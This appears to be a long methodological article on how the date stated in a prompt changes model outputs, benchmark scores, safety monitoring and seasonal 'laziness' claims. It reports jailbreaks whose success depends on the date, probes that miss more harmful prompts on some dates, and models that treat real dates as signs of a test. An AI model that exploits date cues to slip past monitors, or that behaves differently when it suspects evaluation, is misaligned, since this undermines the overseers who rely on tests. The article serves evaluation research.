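The date can also affect monitoring. Developers can flag harmful prompts with an activation probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and set the alarm threshold with 26 April 2026 as the stated date. One kind of probe missed 2.4% of harmful prompts under that date, and 1.4% to 2.6% under nine other plausible dates. Under the eight plausible dates that shifted the model's output most, all in mid-December or mid-January, it missed 3.7% to 4.4%. The test had 346 harmful prompts, so misses rose from about 8 to between 13 and 15. The researchers had seen the results before they chose which of the model's layers to average, so the finding needs to be repeated on new data.

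The largest effect was on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B under the date 26 April 2026. All 786 worked again under the same date, but only 68% to 85% worked under each of the nine other plausible dates. More than half of the prompts failed on at least one of the eight random dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. On Llama-3.1-8B, 84% to 90% of 472 successful prompts still worked after the date changed.

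The set contained only prompts that had succeeded on 26 April, so any change could only reduce the number of successes. The researchers did not count prompts that failed on that date but might have worked on another, so the results do not show that a new date makes the model safer. In a small pilot, changing the batch size from one to four undid 9 of 32 successes, about the same share as the worst plausible date did. The successes were fragile, and the date was one of several things that could undo them.

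Results appear to vary less with the date when the prompts were not selected by their outcome. The researchers also gave all six models 100 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. No plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused them.

### Using one date or several

An evaluator has to decide which date to put in the prompt. Using the same date in every run takes little effort and makes it possible to repeat a run exactly. It is the best way to check whether a software change broke something, because the date cannot be the cause of any difference. It also prevents an evaluator from accidentally giving one model Monday's date and its competitor Tuesday's.

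But pinning hides how much the score depends on the chosen date. Testing two models with the same date can still favour one of them, because a date that helps one is about as likely to hurt the other. If the models are one point apart, another date might reverse their order. A developer could also try several dates and publish only the best score. Testing the stored jailbreaks under the pinned date alone would have been misleading, because all of them worked under that date, but at least 15% failed under each of the other dates the researchers tried.

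Averaging over several dates gives a better estimate of normal performance and shows how much the score varies. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, averaging over nine independent dates would reduce the standard deviation from half a point to about 0.2 points. The dates should come from different months and years, because nine consecutive days would make the two Llama models look steadier than they are and would not show Mistral's sensitivity to the year.

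Averaging over dates cannot make up for a small set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise caused by a model varying its answers to the same question from the noise caused by the choice of questions. Adding dates can reduce only the first kind. Wang recommends comparing models question by question on the same set, which removes much of the effect of some questions being harder than others. On HumanEval, typical models need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the evaluator compares only overall scores. With question-by-question comparison and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points can be enough. For a date test, this means running both models on the same questions under the same set of dates.

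Other parts of the prompt can also affect results. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that rewording prompts without changing their meaning lowered scores by up to about 21%. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) found that no single wording was best across its datasets, and its benchmark averages scores over ten wordings. An evaluator with a limited budget could vary the wording and the date together, but then wouldn't know which of them caused a difference.

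An average over many dates can hide a trigger that affects only one of them. Suppose a model normally scores 70% but fails every item when the date is set to 24 December. Its average over all the dates of 2024 would fall by only 0.2 points, which is smaller than the ordinary difference between two dates. The evaluator should publish the score for each date alongside the average, and keep the result for every item.

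## Testing a claim about a season or holiday

The best-known claim about dates and model behaviour is that GPT-4 did less work in December 2023. Users had been complaining for weeks before anyone suggested the season was the cause. The Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* places the first reports of shorter, less detailed code after OpenAI's developer event on 6 November. Science Times (2023) reports that ChatGPT told one user on the day after Thanksgiving to fill in the remaining data without its help.

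On 8 December, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, writing that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. CFO Dive quotes a further statement that different training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behaviour. OpenAI also said that responses to only some prompts may get worse, which makes a problem hard to find. A ChatGPT user, Mike Swoopskee, had suggested instead that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

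The timing of the complaints fits this explanation poorly. They began in November, and OpenAI's statement left open whether its 11 November update had caused some of them. Users also complain in summer. In August 2024, some people found Claude less helpful than usual, and Anthropic replied that it had found no widespread problem and had not changed the model (Willison, 2024). Users complained about Claude again in August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline in quality to three infrastructure bugs. A wave of complaints in December is therefore weak evidence that the time of year caused it.

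### Lynch's test

On 11 December Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, posted a test of GPT-4 Turbo, which Willison reproduces. Lynch used OpenAI's API to give the model the same coding task, implementing a piece of machine learning without libraries, under two system prompts, one stating that it was May and the other that it was December. He collected 477 completions for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, and a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If both prompts really led to answers of the same average length, a gap at least this large would occur about twice in ten million attempts.

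Lynch changed only the stated date, which made this a better test than comparing answers collected in May with answers collected in December. A change in the service could explain the gap only if he sent all the requests for one month before starting on the other.

The gap was 212 characters, or 5%. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported it as 5% shorter answers and called the winter break hypothesis "not proven". TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* used the same figure to describe the model as about 5% less productive. But Lynch measured the length of the answers, and a shorter program can do everything the user wanted.

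### Was the attempt to repeat it large enough?

Lynch's post does not give the spread of the lengths, but it follows from the p-value. For two groups of n completions with standard deviation s:

t = gap / (s × √(2/n))

A p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a t of about 5.2, so the standard deviation, s, is about 212 / (5.2 × √(2/477)), or 630 characters. Dividing the 212-character gap by s gives a standardised effect of about 0.34. If the lengths follow a bell curve, a random December answer would be shorter than a random May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, the researcher Ian Arawjo objected that the gap was too small for users to notice. These figures support his objection, so even if Lynch's result is right, it can hardly account for the complaints.

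Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, also tried to reproduce the gap. The Ximalaya team describes an attempt by an unnamed user, probably Arawjo, that used 80 completions for each month and a t-test that gave p ≈ 0.089. On 12 December, Arawjo posted that he still couldn't reproduce the result "at N=240". The text of the post does not include a p-value or make clear whether there were 240 completions per month or in total.

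The sample size matters because a small test can easily miss a real gap. Testers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that the test would detect the gap in 80% of attempts if it existed. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of completions needed for each month is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (630/212)² ≈ 140

| Completions per month | Chance of detecting a gap as large as Lynch's |
|---|---|
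| 80 (the attempt with p ≈ 0.089) | 56% |
| 120 (if Arawjo's 240 covered both months) | 74% |
| 240 (if Arawjo's 240 was for each month) | 96% |

The attempt with 80 completions had only about an even chance of detecting a gap as large as Lynch's, and its result hardly contradicts Lynch's. If the December completions were again shorter and the spread was the same, a p-value of 0.089 implies a gap of about 170 characters, with a 95% confidence interval from −26 to 366. That range includes both zero and Lynch's 212.

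Arawjo's larger attempt is stronger evidence. If it used 240 completions per month, it is good evidence against a gap as large as Lynch's. If it used 120, it would miss such a gap about a quarter of the time, which is more than the usual standard allows. The true chance of a miss is probably higher in both cases, because people tend to post striking results, and these tend to overstate the effect. Arawjo's conclusion that ChatGPT has no "seasonal affective disorder" was therefore too strong. An estimate of the gap with its margin of error would have been more useful. At 240 completions per month, that margin would have been about 113 characters either way.

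Arawjo also argued that Lynch should not have used a t-test, because the lengths did not follow a bell curve according to the Shapiro-Wilk test. van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and found no difference. But the t-test compares averages, and the averages of 477 lengths will follow something close to a bell curve even if the individual lengths don't, unless a few answers are enormously long. A test based on ranks would have been a sensible check, but the change of test is unlikely to explain why Arawjo found no difference when Lynch's t-test gave a p-value of two in ten million.

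### The problem with one date per month

A more serious flaw in Lynch's test is that it compares only two system prompts, which collecting more completions from the same prompts would not fix. The 477 completions for December show precisely how GPT-4 Turbo responds to one prompt that mentions December, but they amount to only one observation of December. Similarly, testing 477 pupils at one state school and 477 at one private school would compare those two schools, but would not show whether state and private schools differ in general.

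Any edit to a prompt can change the output, so two prompts that mention different dates will usually produce slightly different average lengths whatever the dates mean. Suppose an evaluator uses D dates from each month and collects n completions for each date. The squared standard error of the gap between the months is then:

SE² = 2 × (date variance / D + completion variance / (D × n))

The completion variance is the spread among answers to the same prompt, here 630². The date variance is the spread among the true average lengths for different dates in the same month. Extra completions reduce only the completion variance term, so the evaluator needs extra dates to reduce the date variance term.

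Nobody has published how much GPT-4 Turbo's response length varies from date to date, so the table uses an assumed standard deviation of 100 characters, about 2.4% of the average length.

| Dates per month | Completions per date | Standard error | Lynch's gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 477 | 147 characters | 1.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 141 characters | 1.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 75 characters | 2.8 |
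| 10 | 48 | 60 characters | 3.5 |
| 20 | 24 | 52 characters | 4.1 |

Lynch's gap is 5.2 standard errors in a t-test that ignores differences between dates, but only 1.4 when the test allows for them. A gap of 1.4 is unremarkable, and a million more completions of the same two prompts would barely strengthen the evidence. Using 20 dates from each month would restore most of the evidence with about the same number of completions. The Ximalaya team estimates that Lynch's run cost about $28, and the better design would have cost about the same.

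The conclusion depends on the assumed 100 characters. Lynch's gap stops being significant once the standard deviation between dates exceeds about 70 characters, or 1.7% of the average length, which seems plausible. Zahran and colleagues found that replacing one plausible date with another changed the length of a model's answer by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. However, those were single answers with greedy decoding, and the average of many sampled answers should change less.

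This also changes how to read the disagreement between Lynch and Arawjo. If Arawjo had reproduced the gap with the same two prompts, he would have confirmed that those prompts differ, but that would have been little evidence about winter. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CFO Dive that training text dated December might be less detailed than text dated May, but that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Random variation in the sampled answers cannot plausibly explain Lynch's figures, but chance in which two prompts he compared can.

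### Evidence since 2023

TechRadar mentions one report of a successful reproduction but gives no details. No test published since then seems to compare how much work a model does on many dates inside and outside the holiday season. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no shared trend over the year in their 2024 date sweeps, but they measured accuracy, and a model could write shorter answers without becoming less accurate.

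The two Llama models that Zahran and colleagues tested came closest to showing a winter effect. The month explained 41% to 63% of the variation in how strongly a date shifted these models' output, while the year explained at most 11%. The researchers selected the six dates with the largest shifts for each model and benchmark, and 40 of the 48 dates selected for the Llama models fell in mid-December or mid-January.

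On two benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B also scored worse on its selected dates than on random ones. Across these two cases and a third involving gpt-oss-20B, the selected dates lowered scores by an average of 2.8 to 5.6 points, while the effect of random dates ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.1. No single date caused a statistically significant loss, and in the other 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the selected dates were no worse than random ones.

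The pattern in the Llama models could come from the December 2023 cutoff in their template or the researchers' July baseline rather than from an association with winter. To test this, an evaluator could change the stated cutoff to June and also measure the shifts from a January baseline. If the largest shifts still occurred in midwinter, a seasonal association would become more plausible.

### A protocol for seasonal claims

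Before collecting any answers, the evaluator should write down the claim, including the dates it covers and the direction of the effect. Lynch compared May with December, but the twelve months form 66 pairs, and at least one pair is likely to show a large gap. The explanation that a model learned a seasonal pattern from people can also fit almost any season. UConn Today's *Study: Long Breaks Tied to Dip in Cognitive Test Performance* (2026) reports that people's scores on laboratory tests of general thinking skills were consistently lowest in summer. If a model had written less in July, someone could have cited that finding to explain it.

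Testers should also choose the main outcome in advance, and it should measure the work done. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) records both the length of each answer and how much of the requested content it contains. In one test, a user asked for eight to ten challenges and GPT-4o stopped after five. That answer still received a coverage score of 0.90, so counting the requested items may be safer than using a graded score.

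*LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models write to a requested length, describes two kinds of refusal that fit the complaints of 2023. In a direct refusal, the model declines and provides almost nothing relevant, while in a refusal with attempt, it calls the full task impractical and gives an outline or a partial answer. For a coding assistant, a good main outcome would be the share of requested functions that are present and pass their tests, with length and both kinds of refusal as secondary outcomes.

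The evaluator needs more than one task, because a date might happen to change the model's approach to one task and no other. The evaluator can use 24 tasks and collect one completion of each for 20 dates inside the season and 20 outside, which makes 960 completions, almost the same as Lynch's 954. Subtracting each task's overall average from its results prevents long tasks from dominating. If the spreads match those assumed in the table above, this design would detect a gap of about 145 characters, or 3.5%, with 80% power. The gap would have to be larger if the season affected some tasks much more than others, so the evaluator should also report how many of the 24 tasks show the decline.

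A test should send all its requests in random order within one session, because a model's output can change from day to day for other reasons. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that on six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff from usual and wrote comments 16% longer, probably because a different model or configuration was running under the same name. That difference in length is three times Lynch's gap. Performance may also vary with the actual time of day and day of the week, which is the subject of *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026).

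### Shuffling the date labels

A shuffle test treats each date as one observation. The evaluator averages the results for each date and calculates the gap between dates inside and outside the season. A program then randomly reassigns the labels "inside" and "outside" to the dates, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. The test does not require the data to follow a bell curve, so Arawjo's objection does not apply.

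It also shows why Lynch's design is weak. With one date in each group, there are only two ways to assign the labels, and both give a gap of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is 1 regardless of the number of completions. Four dates in each group can give a p-value as low as 0.029, and with 20 in each group there are about 138 billion ways to assign the labels.

Shuffling works only if the dates would be interchangeable if there were no seasonal effect. In the Llama models they would not be, because dates in the same month tend to have similar effects. Zahran and colleagues make this point about their own monitoring results, where eight dates came from two parts of the calendar and so were not eight independent observations. Twenty December dates all contain the word "December", and a model may react to that word for reasons unrelated to holidays.

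The evaluator could instead shuffle whole months, but then December would come last among the twelve by chance about 8% of the time, however many dates or completions were used. It is better to compare dates that share a month name. For a claim about Christmas, the evaluator can compare 1–14 December with 18–31 December and shuffle the labels within the month. Repeating this in March, May and October would show whether high day numbers alone make a difference. Comparing dates within December cannot test the idea that people slow down throughout the month, so the evaluator would need cues that leave out the month's name.

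Testing many holidays raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten holidays and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the tests are independent. The same shuffles can correct for this. For each shuffle, the evaluator records the largest decline among the ten holidays, measured in standard errors. The evaluator then accepts a holiday's decline in the unshuffled data only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. A one-day holiday also provides only one date per year, so the evaluator needs several years of data for each. Any holiday that passes should be tested again on new tasks.

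### What would show a learned association

A significant gap between dates could still be caused by the text of the dates. A learned association should follow the meaning of the date when the text changes. Holidays that move between years are especially useful for testing this. Lunar New Year falls on 17 February in 2026 and on 6 February in 2027, so an evaluator can compare those dates with 6 February 2026 and 17 February 2027. Both groups contain the same days, month and years, and only the pairing differs. A consistent decline on the two holidays would be hard to explain by spelling, although the evaluator should also balance the weekdays. The evaluator should check in a separate conversation that the model knows when the holiday falls.

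Testing at Lunar New Year also shows whether the association extends beyond Western holidays. The evaluator should run this test in both Chinese and English, since a model may have learned the association only from Chinese text. A decline at Christmas but not at Lunar New Year could still reflect a learned association, but a narrow one.

Moving the user to the Southern Hemisphere separates winter from Christmas. If the system prompt places the user in Melbourne, an effect tied to cold, dark months should move to July, while one tied to Christmas should stay in December. Adding a location can itself change the results. In a preliminary test of Llama 3.1 8B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing the user's stated location moved accuracy about as much as changing the date. The evaluator should therefore run every date with a location in each hemisphere, such as Melbourne and London,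 and compare the two seasonal gaps.

| Change to the test | Association with Christmas | Association with winter | Reaction to the text of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the user in Melbourne | Decline stays in December | Decline moves to July | No consistent move to July |
| Write "2026-12-24" for "24 December 2026" | Decline remains | Decline remains | Decline changes or disappears |
| Compare early with late December | Late December is worse | Little difference | No consistent difference |
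| Mention wrapping presents, with no date | Some decline | Little decline | No consistent decline |
| Mention snow and short days, with no date | Little decline | Some decline | No consistent decline |

The effect should also appear in several models. The noise in earlier date sweeps was specific to each model, whereas models from different developers learn from much of the same public writing. If five unrelated models all did less work when given a late December date, the natural explanation would be an association they had all learned from that writing. An effect in only one model would be harder to interpret, because that model's later training might have created an association that the others lack.

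The evaluator should include a task where the season ought to matter, because a finding of no effect is convincing only if the test could have detected one. In one candidate task, from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model simulated travellers' choices after a prompt stating that they were planning a summer or winter trip. The researchers compared the two sets of choices using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.359 for travellers leaving from Fort Wayne, a small airport in Indiana, and lower for large hubs such as Atlanta. Changing the traveller's age had a larger effect than changing the season.

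Those prompts named the season, so the evaluator should adapt the task to give only a date. The evaluator also needs to compare two batches of answers for the same season, because random variation alone produces a distance above zero. If a July date and a January date lead to different trips but the same amount of finished code, the model has evidently used the season, so the lack of an effect on its coding is informative.

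Researchers could also test Zaharia's suggestion about the training text. They could check whether dated answers on a public programming forum are shorter or less complete in late December than in other weeks, for questions of similar difficulty. If there is no such difference, the proposed source of the winter break becomes much less plausible. Even if there is one, only tests on the model can show whether it learned to connect the dates with the quality of the writing.

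## Making a model act as if it were another date

An evaluator who replays the Christmas Eve request in July puts 24 December in the prompt and relies on the model to treat that date as the present. The seasonal tests also depend on the model accepting the date it is given. But a model can state the new date when asked and still write as if it were another year, or it can take the date as a sign that it is being tested.

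### Two measures of a model's current year

van Adrichem and colleagues, a group at Stanford, measured in two ways which year a model takes to be the present.

The named year is the one the model gives when asked for the current year. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." They took the model's most likely answer to each and averaged the years.

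The implied year comes from the verb tense the model predicts. "In 1960 there" usually continues with "was", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers gave a model this opening for every year in a range and compared the total probability of the past forms ("was" and "were") with that of the present and future forms ("is", "are" and "will"). The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more likely. For example, if a model gives the past forms 55% and the other forms 38% for 2022, then 40% and 52% for 2023, its implied year is 2023.

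The implied year closely tracks the end of a model's training data. In 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat, it differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, based on which dated versions of Wikipedia articles a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

Prompts about facts worked much less well. The researchers tried openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", but the models mostly used the past tense even for events after their training. The researchers also asked for the latest holders of 18 titles, such as US president and Olympic host city. The chat models declined to answer 54% of these questions and gave an up-to-date answer to only 25%. An evaluator therefore can't replace the verb test with a question about who is president.

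### How models learn the two years

The researchers followed both years through the training of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The implied year appears during pre-training, when a model learns to predict a large collection of text. OLMo 2 has two pre-training stages. After the first, the implied year was 2021 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 2022 for the version with 7 billion. After the second, they were 2023 and 2024. Counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in the training text gives an implied year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, so the models probably learned the implied year from how people write about past and future years.

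At that point the smaller model did not consistently name the same year. Its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers, all its answers were 2023.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more. The model still answered consistently, but the year it gave was 2021. In other runs, the researchers shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, and the year the model named shifted with them. Learning to follow instructions seems to have made the answers consistent, while the years in the examples largely determined which year the model named.

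The two years also depend on different computations inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers found a single direction in the internal states at the last token of the year that controls the tense. Replacing its value with that from another year usually switched the verb. They found no equivalent for the named year. When they switched off parts of the model, which parts mattered depended on how the question was worded.

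### Attempts to move both years

van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change the present year with a system prompt reading "The current year is" followed by a target year. They used all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of the smaller model that had seen this kind of system prompt during fine-tuning named the target year in 94.6% of cases. Without that preparation, the model succeeded in 50.7%.

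The prepared model's implied year matched the target for only six of 351 years (1.7%). The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the system prompt stated.

The researchers also tried changing the model itself, through the fine-tuning on shifted years and through weight editing, which directly changes selected weights to alter a particular fact or association. They made separate weight edits for the named year and the implied year. Each cell in the table gives the named year first and the implied year second.

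| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the named year | Edit aimed at the implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
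| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit moved the year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged. Fine-tuning moved the implied year forward by up to about three decades but never to earlier than 2020. Perhaps the model had already been trained on so many sentences describing the 2000s and 2010s in the past tense that a relatively small amount of fine-tuning text could not outweigh them.

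The 2029 row is the most relevant to evaluators, who rarely need to move a date by a century. In that row, the system prompt moved both years to the target. The 1.7% figure comes mostly from targets decades away, so it does not show that a shift of one or two years will fail.

Results for newer models were more mixed. The researchers tested only the system prompt on these models and counted a success only if the year matched exactly.

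| Model | Named year matches | Implied year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model's implied year matched 187 of the 351 targets, so a prompt can have far more effect than it did in the small OLMo model. The 9-billion-parameter version named the right year every time, but its implied year almost never matched the target. An evaluator needs to measure the implied year in the model under test, because it can't be predicted from the named year or the model's size. The study did not include any large proprietary models.

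### What a partly moved date means for a test

Suppose an evaluator sets the year to 2035 to see whether a coding assistant becomes more cautious about old software libraries. The assistant correctly says it is 2035, but its recommendations don't change. The date may not affect them, or they may depend on the sense of time the model learned in pre-training, in which the present is still 2024. The same problem arises with a planted trigger that responds to news from a later year, because stating the year may not activate it.

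The second possibility is still speculative, because nobody seems to have shown that the implied year affects anything other than verb tense. The experiments also changed only the year, so they provide no evidence about moving a date from July to December. A fixed implied year is a minor concern if the Christmas Eve replay keeps the year 2026, but it matters more in tests that simulate a distant year.

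### Pretending that it is earlier

Moving the date back creates another problem if the model's training data covers what happened next. An evaluator in 2028 might want to replay the Christmas Eve request on a model trained on text about 2027. One attempted fix is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to use only knowledge from before a certain date.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), by Gao and colleagues, tested prompted cutoffs on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. The researchers counted an instruction as successful when it moved the model's answer towards the one that was correct at the earlier date.

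| What the model should ignore | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
| A new meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that changed the answer | When are the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

For the Olympics, the right answer is 2020, the scheduled year. The Games took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, which does not appear in the question. To answer correctly, a model must work out which facts depend on later events. Models that reason before answering did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 17% for GPT-4o.

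These figures may overstate performance, because the first and third types of question offered only two answers, one for each cutoff. In free text, a model has many more opportunities to use later knowledge.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several such tasks in *ExAnte*, a benchmark presented at the EACL conference. In one, they told the model to assume that it was a day in 2022 and asked for a company's share price a year later. They first checked that the model could give the real price, then counted an answer within 3% of it as a leak of later knowledge. GPT-4o leaked 87% of the time. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut this to 7%.

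However, the answers also became much less sensible. The average gap between GPT-4o's forecasts and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491, more than the price of most of the shares at the time. The model avoided the real price but did not produce the kind of forecast that someone in 2022 would have made, and an evaluator who measured only leaks would have missed this.

Leaks were also more common when the stated date was close to the event. Liu and colleagues asked models for the exact dates of unexpected events, such as disasters, that happened after the stated date. With no extra instruction, GPT-4o gave the real date 67% of the time when the event was a week away and 12% when it was a year away. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 97% and 86%. Asking Gemini to check its own answer for knowledge from after the stated date reduced its one-week figure to 20%. But the questions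 presupposed that the event had happened, which contradicted the stated date.

When the researchers asked models for notable research papers published before a given date, no combination of model and prompt reduced leakage below 38%. The benchmark tested models from 2024, so current models may do better.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions from the prediction site Metaculus, some of which had resolved before the models' real training cutoffs and others afterwards. If a prompted cutoff made later knowledge unavailable, a model should do equally well on both groups. The study concludes that prompted cutoffs fail this test.

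Better prompts can help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that two prompts based on recall consistently worked better than direct answers or ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on questions like the one about the Olympics. Even so, the model still has the knowledge it is told to avoid. If the test requires a model that doesn't know what came next, the evaluator should use one whose training ended before the date.

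An evaluator who has to use a newer model needs a rule for spotting leaks of later knowledge. The rule in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) allows a model to describe a later event as scheduled if people knew about the plan at the time, but not to say that the event has taken place.

### When a model rejects the true date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model insisted that it was 2024 and suggested that Karpathy was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* says the model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. After a web search, the model accepted the date and apologised.

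The story spread widely, but it describes one conversation that one user chose to post. It doesn't show how often Gemini 3 rejected the date, or whether putting the date in the system prompt would have worked better than Karpathy telling the model the date.

jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, gives better evidence because the post quotes both the questions and parts of the model's reasoning. On 12 February 2026, jefftk asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The answer was correct, but the reasoning described news reports from 2026 as "red flags" that suggested an alternate reality or satire. When jefftk asked which language models were the most advanced, the reasoning treated GPT-5.2 and other real models as fictional.

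In another example, jefftk asked a model about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House. In its reasoning, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that it was in a test. It cited the current date in the prompt as further evidence. That date was correct, so an evaluator can't assume that giving the true date will stop a model from suspecting a test.

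In the last example, about the most surprising events of 2026, Gemini considered in its reasoning that the system clock might be wrong or that it might be in a "testing mode", then settled on writing a forecast as if it were news. jefftk reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so checking only the answers would have missed most of this reasoning. The post is a selection of striking cases and does not include a count of how many ordinary questions produced no such reasoning.

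Similar confusion appeared before Gemini 3. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by Willison about Nano Banana, a Google image model with a documented training cutoff of June 2025. When Willison asked it for key events of December 2024, it replied that the date was in the future.

Models may reject recent dates partly because they place their own training cutoff too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that models give with those their developers state. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, about two years too early. This error would make the true date seem further past the cutoff than it is. It is unknown whether this explains Gemini's behaviour.

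### Measuring test suspicion

There is little measured evidence on whether date cues make models suspect a test. The most direct comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated during a security test in July 2026. They recorded the reasons models gave for such claims, one of which was that the timestamps consistently pointed to mid-2026. This reason was rare, at about 1%, and it was a poor one because a real project in July 2026 would have had the same timestamps.

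Other studies show that suspicion of any kind is hard to measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored 3,000 outputs from each of six open models for remarks about being in a test. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no such remark, and at most 0.2% contained an explicit one. If an evaluator sees no remarks in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore used a second measure. They showed a model two transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. GPT-5.5 picked it only 1% of the time, although it very rarely mentioned tests while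 being tested.

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's unprompted remarks as a lower bound on test suspicion and the comparison as close to an upper bound. The gap can be very large, because a model may be able to spot a test when asked but otherwise never consider whether it is being tested.

An evaluator who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning may miss signs that the model suspects a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found more of these signs in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in the summaries. In the same study, adding a note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias the researchers were measuring. A false date that made a model suspicious could therefore change the result too.

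None of these studies changed only the date and measured the effect on whether a model suspects it is being tested. The Gemini transcripts show that a model's reasoning can cite the date as evidence of a test, but they don't show that the model would have been less suspicious without the date.

### A manipulation check

In psychology, a "manipulation check" tests whether an experiment changed what it was supposed to change. An evaluator who gives a model a false date needs to know whether the model treats that date as the present and whether the date makes it suspicious.

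The evaluator should ask the model for the date in a separate conversation with the same system prompt, because the question might draw attention to the date and affect the main task. An indirect question is also useful. One of the prompts from van Adrichem and colleagues asks what year it is and what weekday Valentine's Day falls on, so the model has to use the year as well as repeat it. An evaluator who changes only the day could ask how many days are left in the month.

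To test the implied year, the evaluator runs the "In [year] there" test with the true date and then with the false one, filling in each year from about ten years before the earlier date to ten years after the later one. If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the evaluator can ask the model many times to continue the sentence with one word and count how often each verb appears. If the implied year doesn't change, a finding that the date had no effect applies only to stating the date, not to how the model would behave if that year had really arrived.

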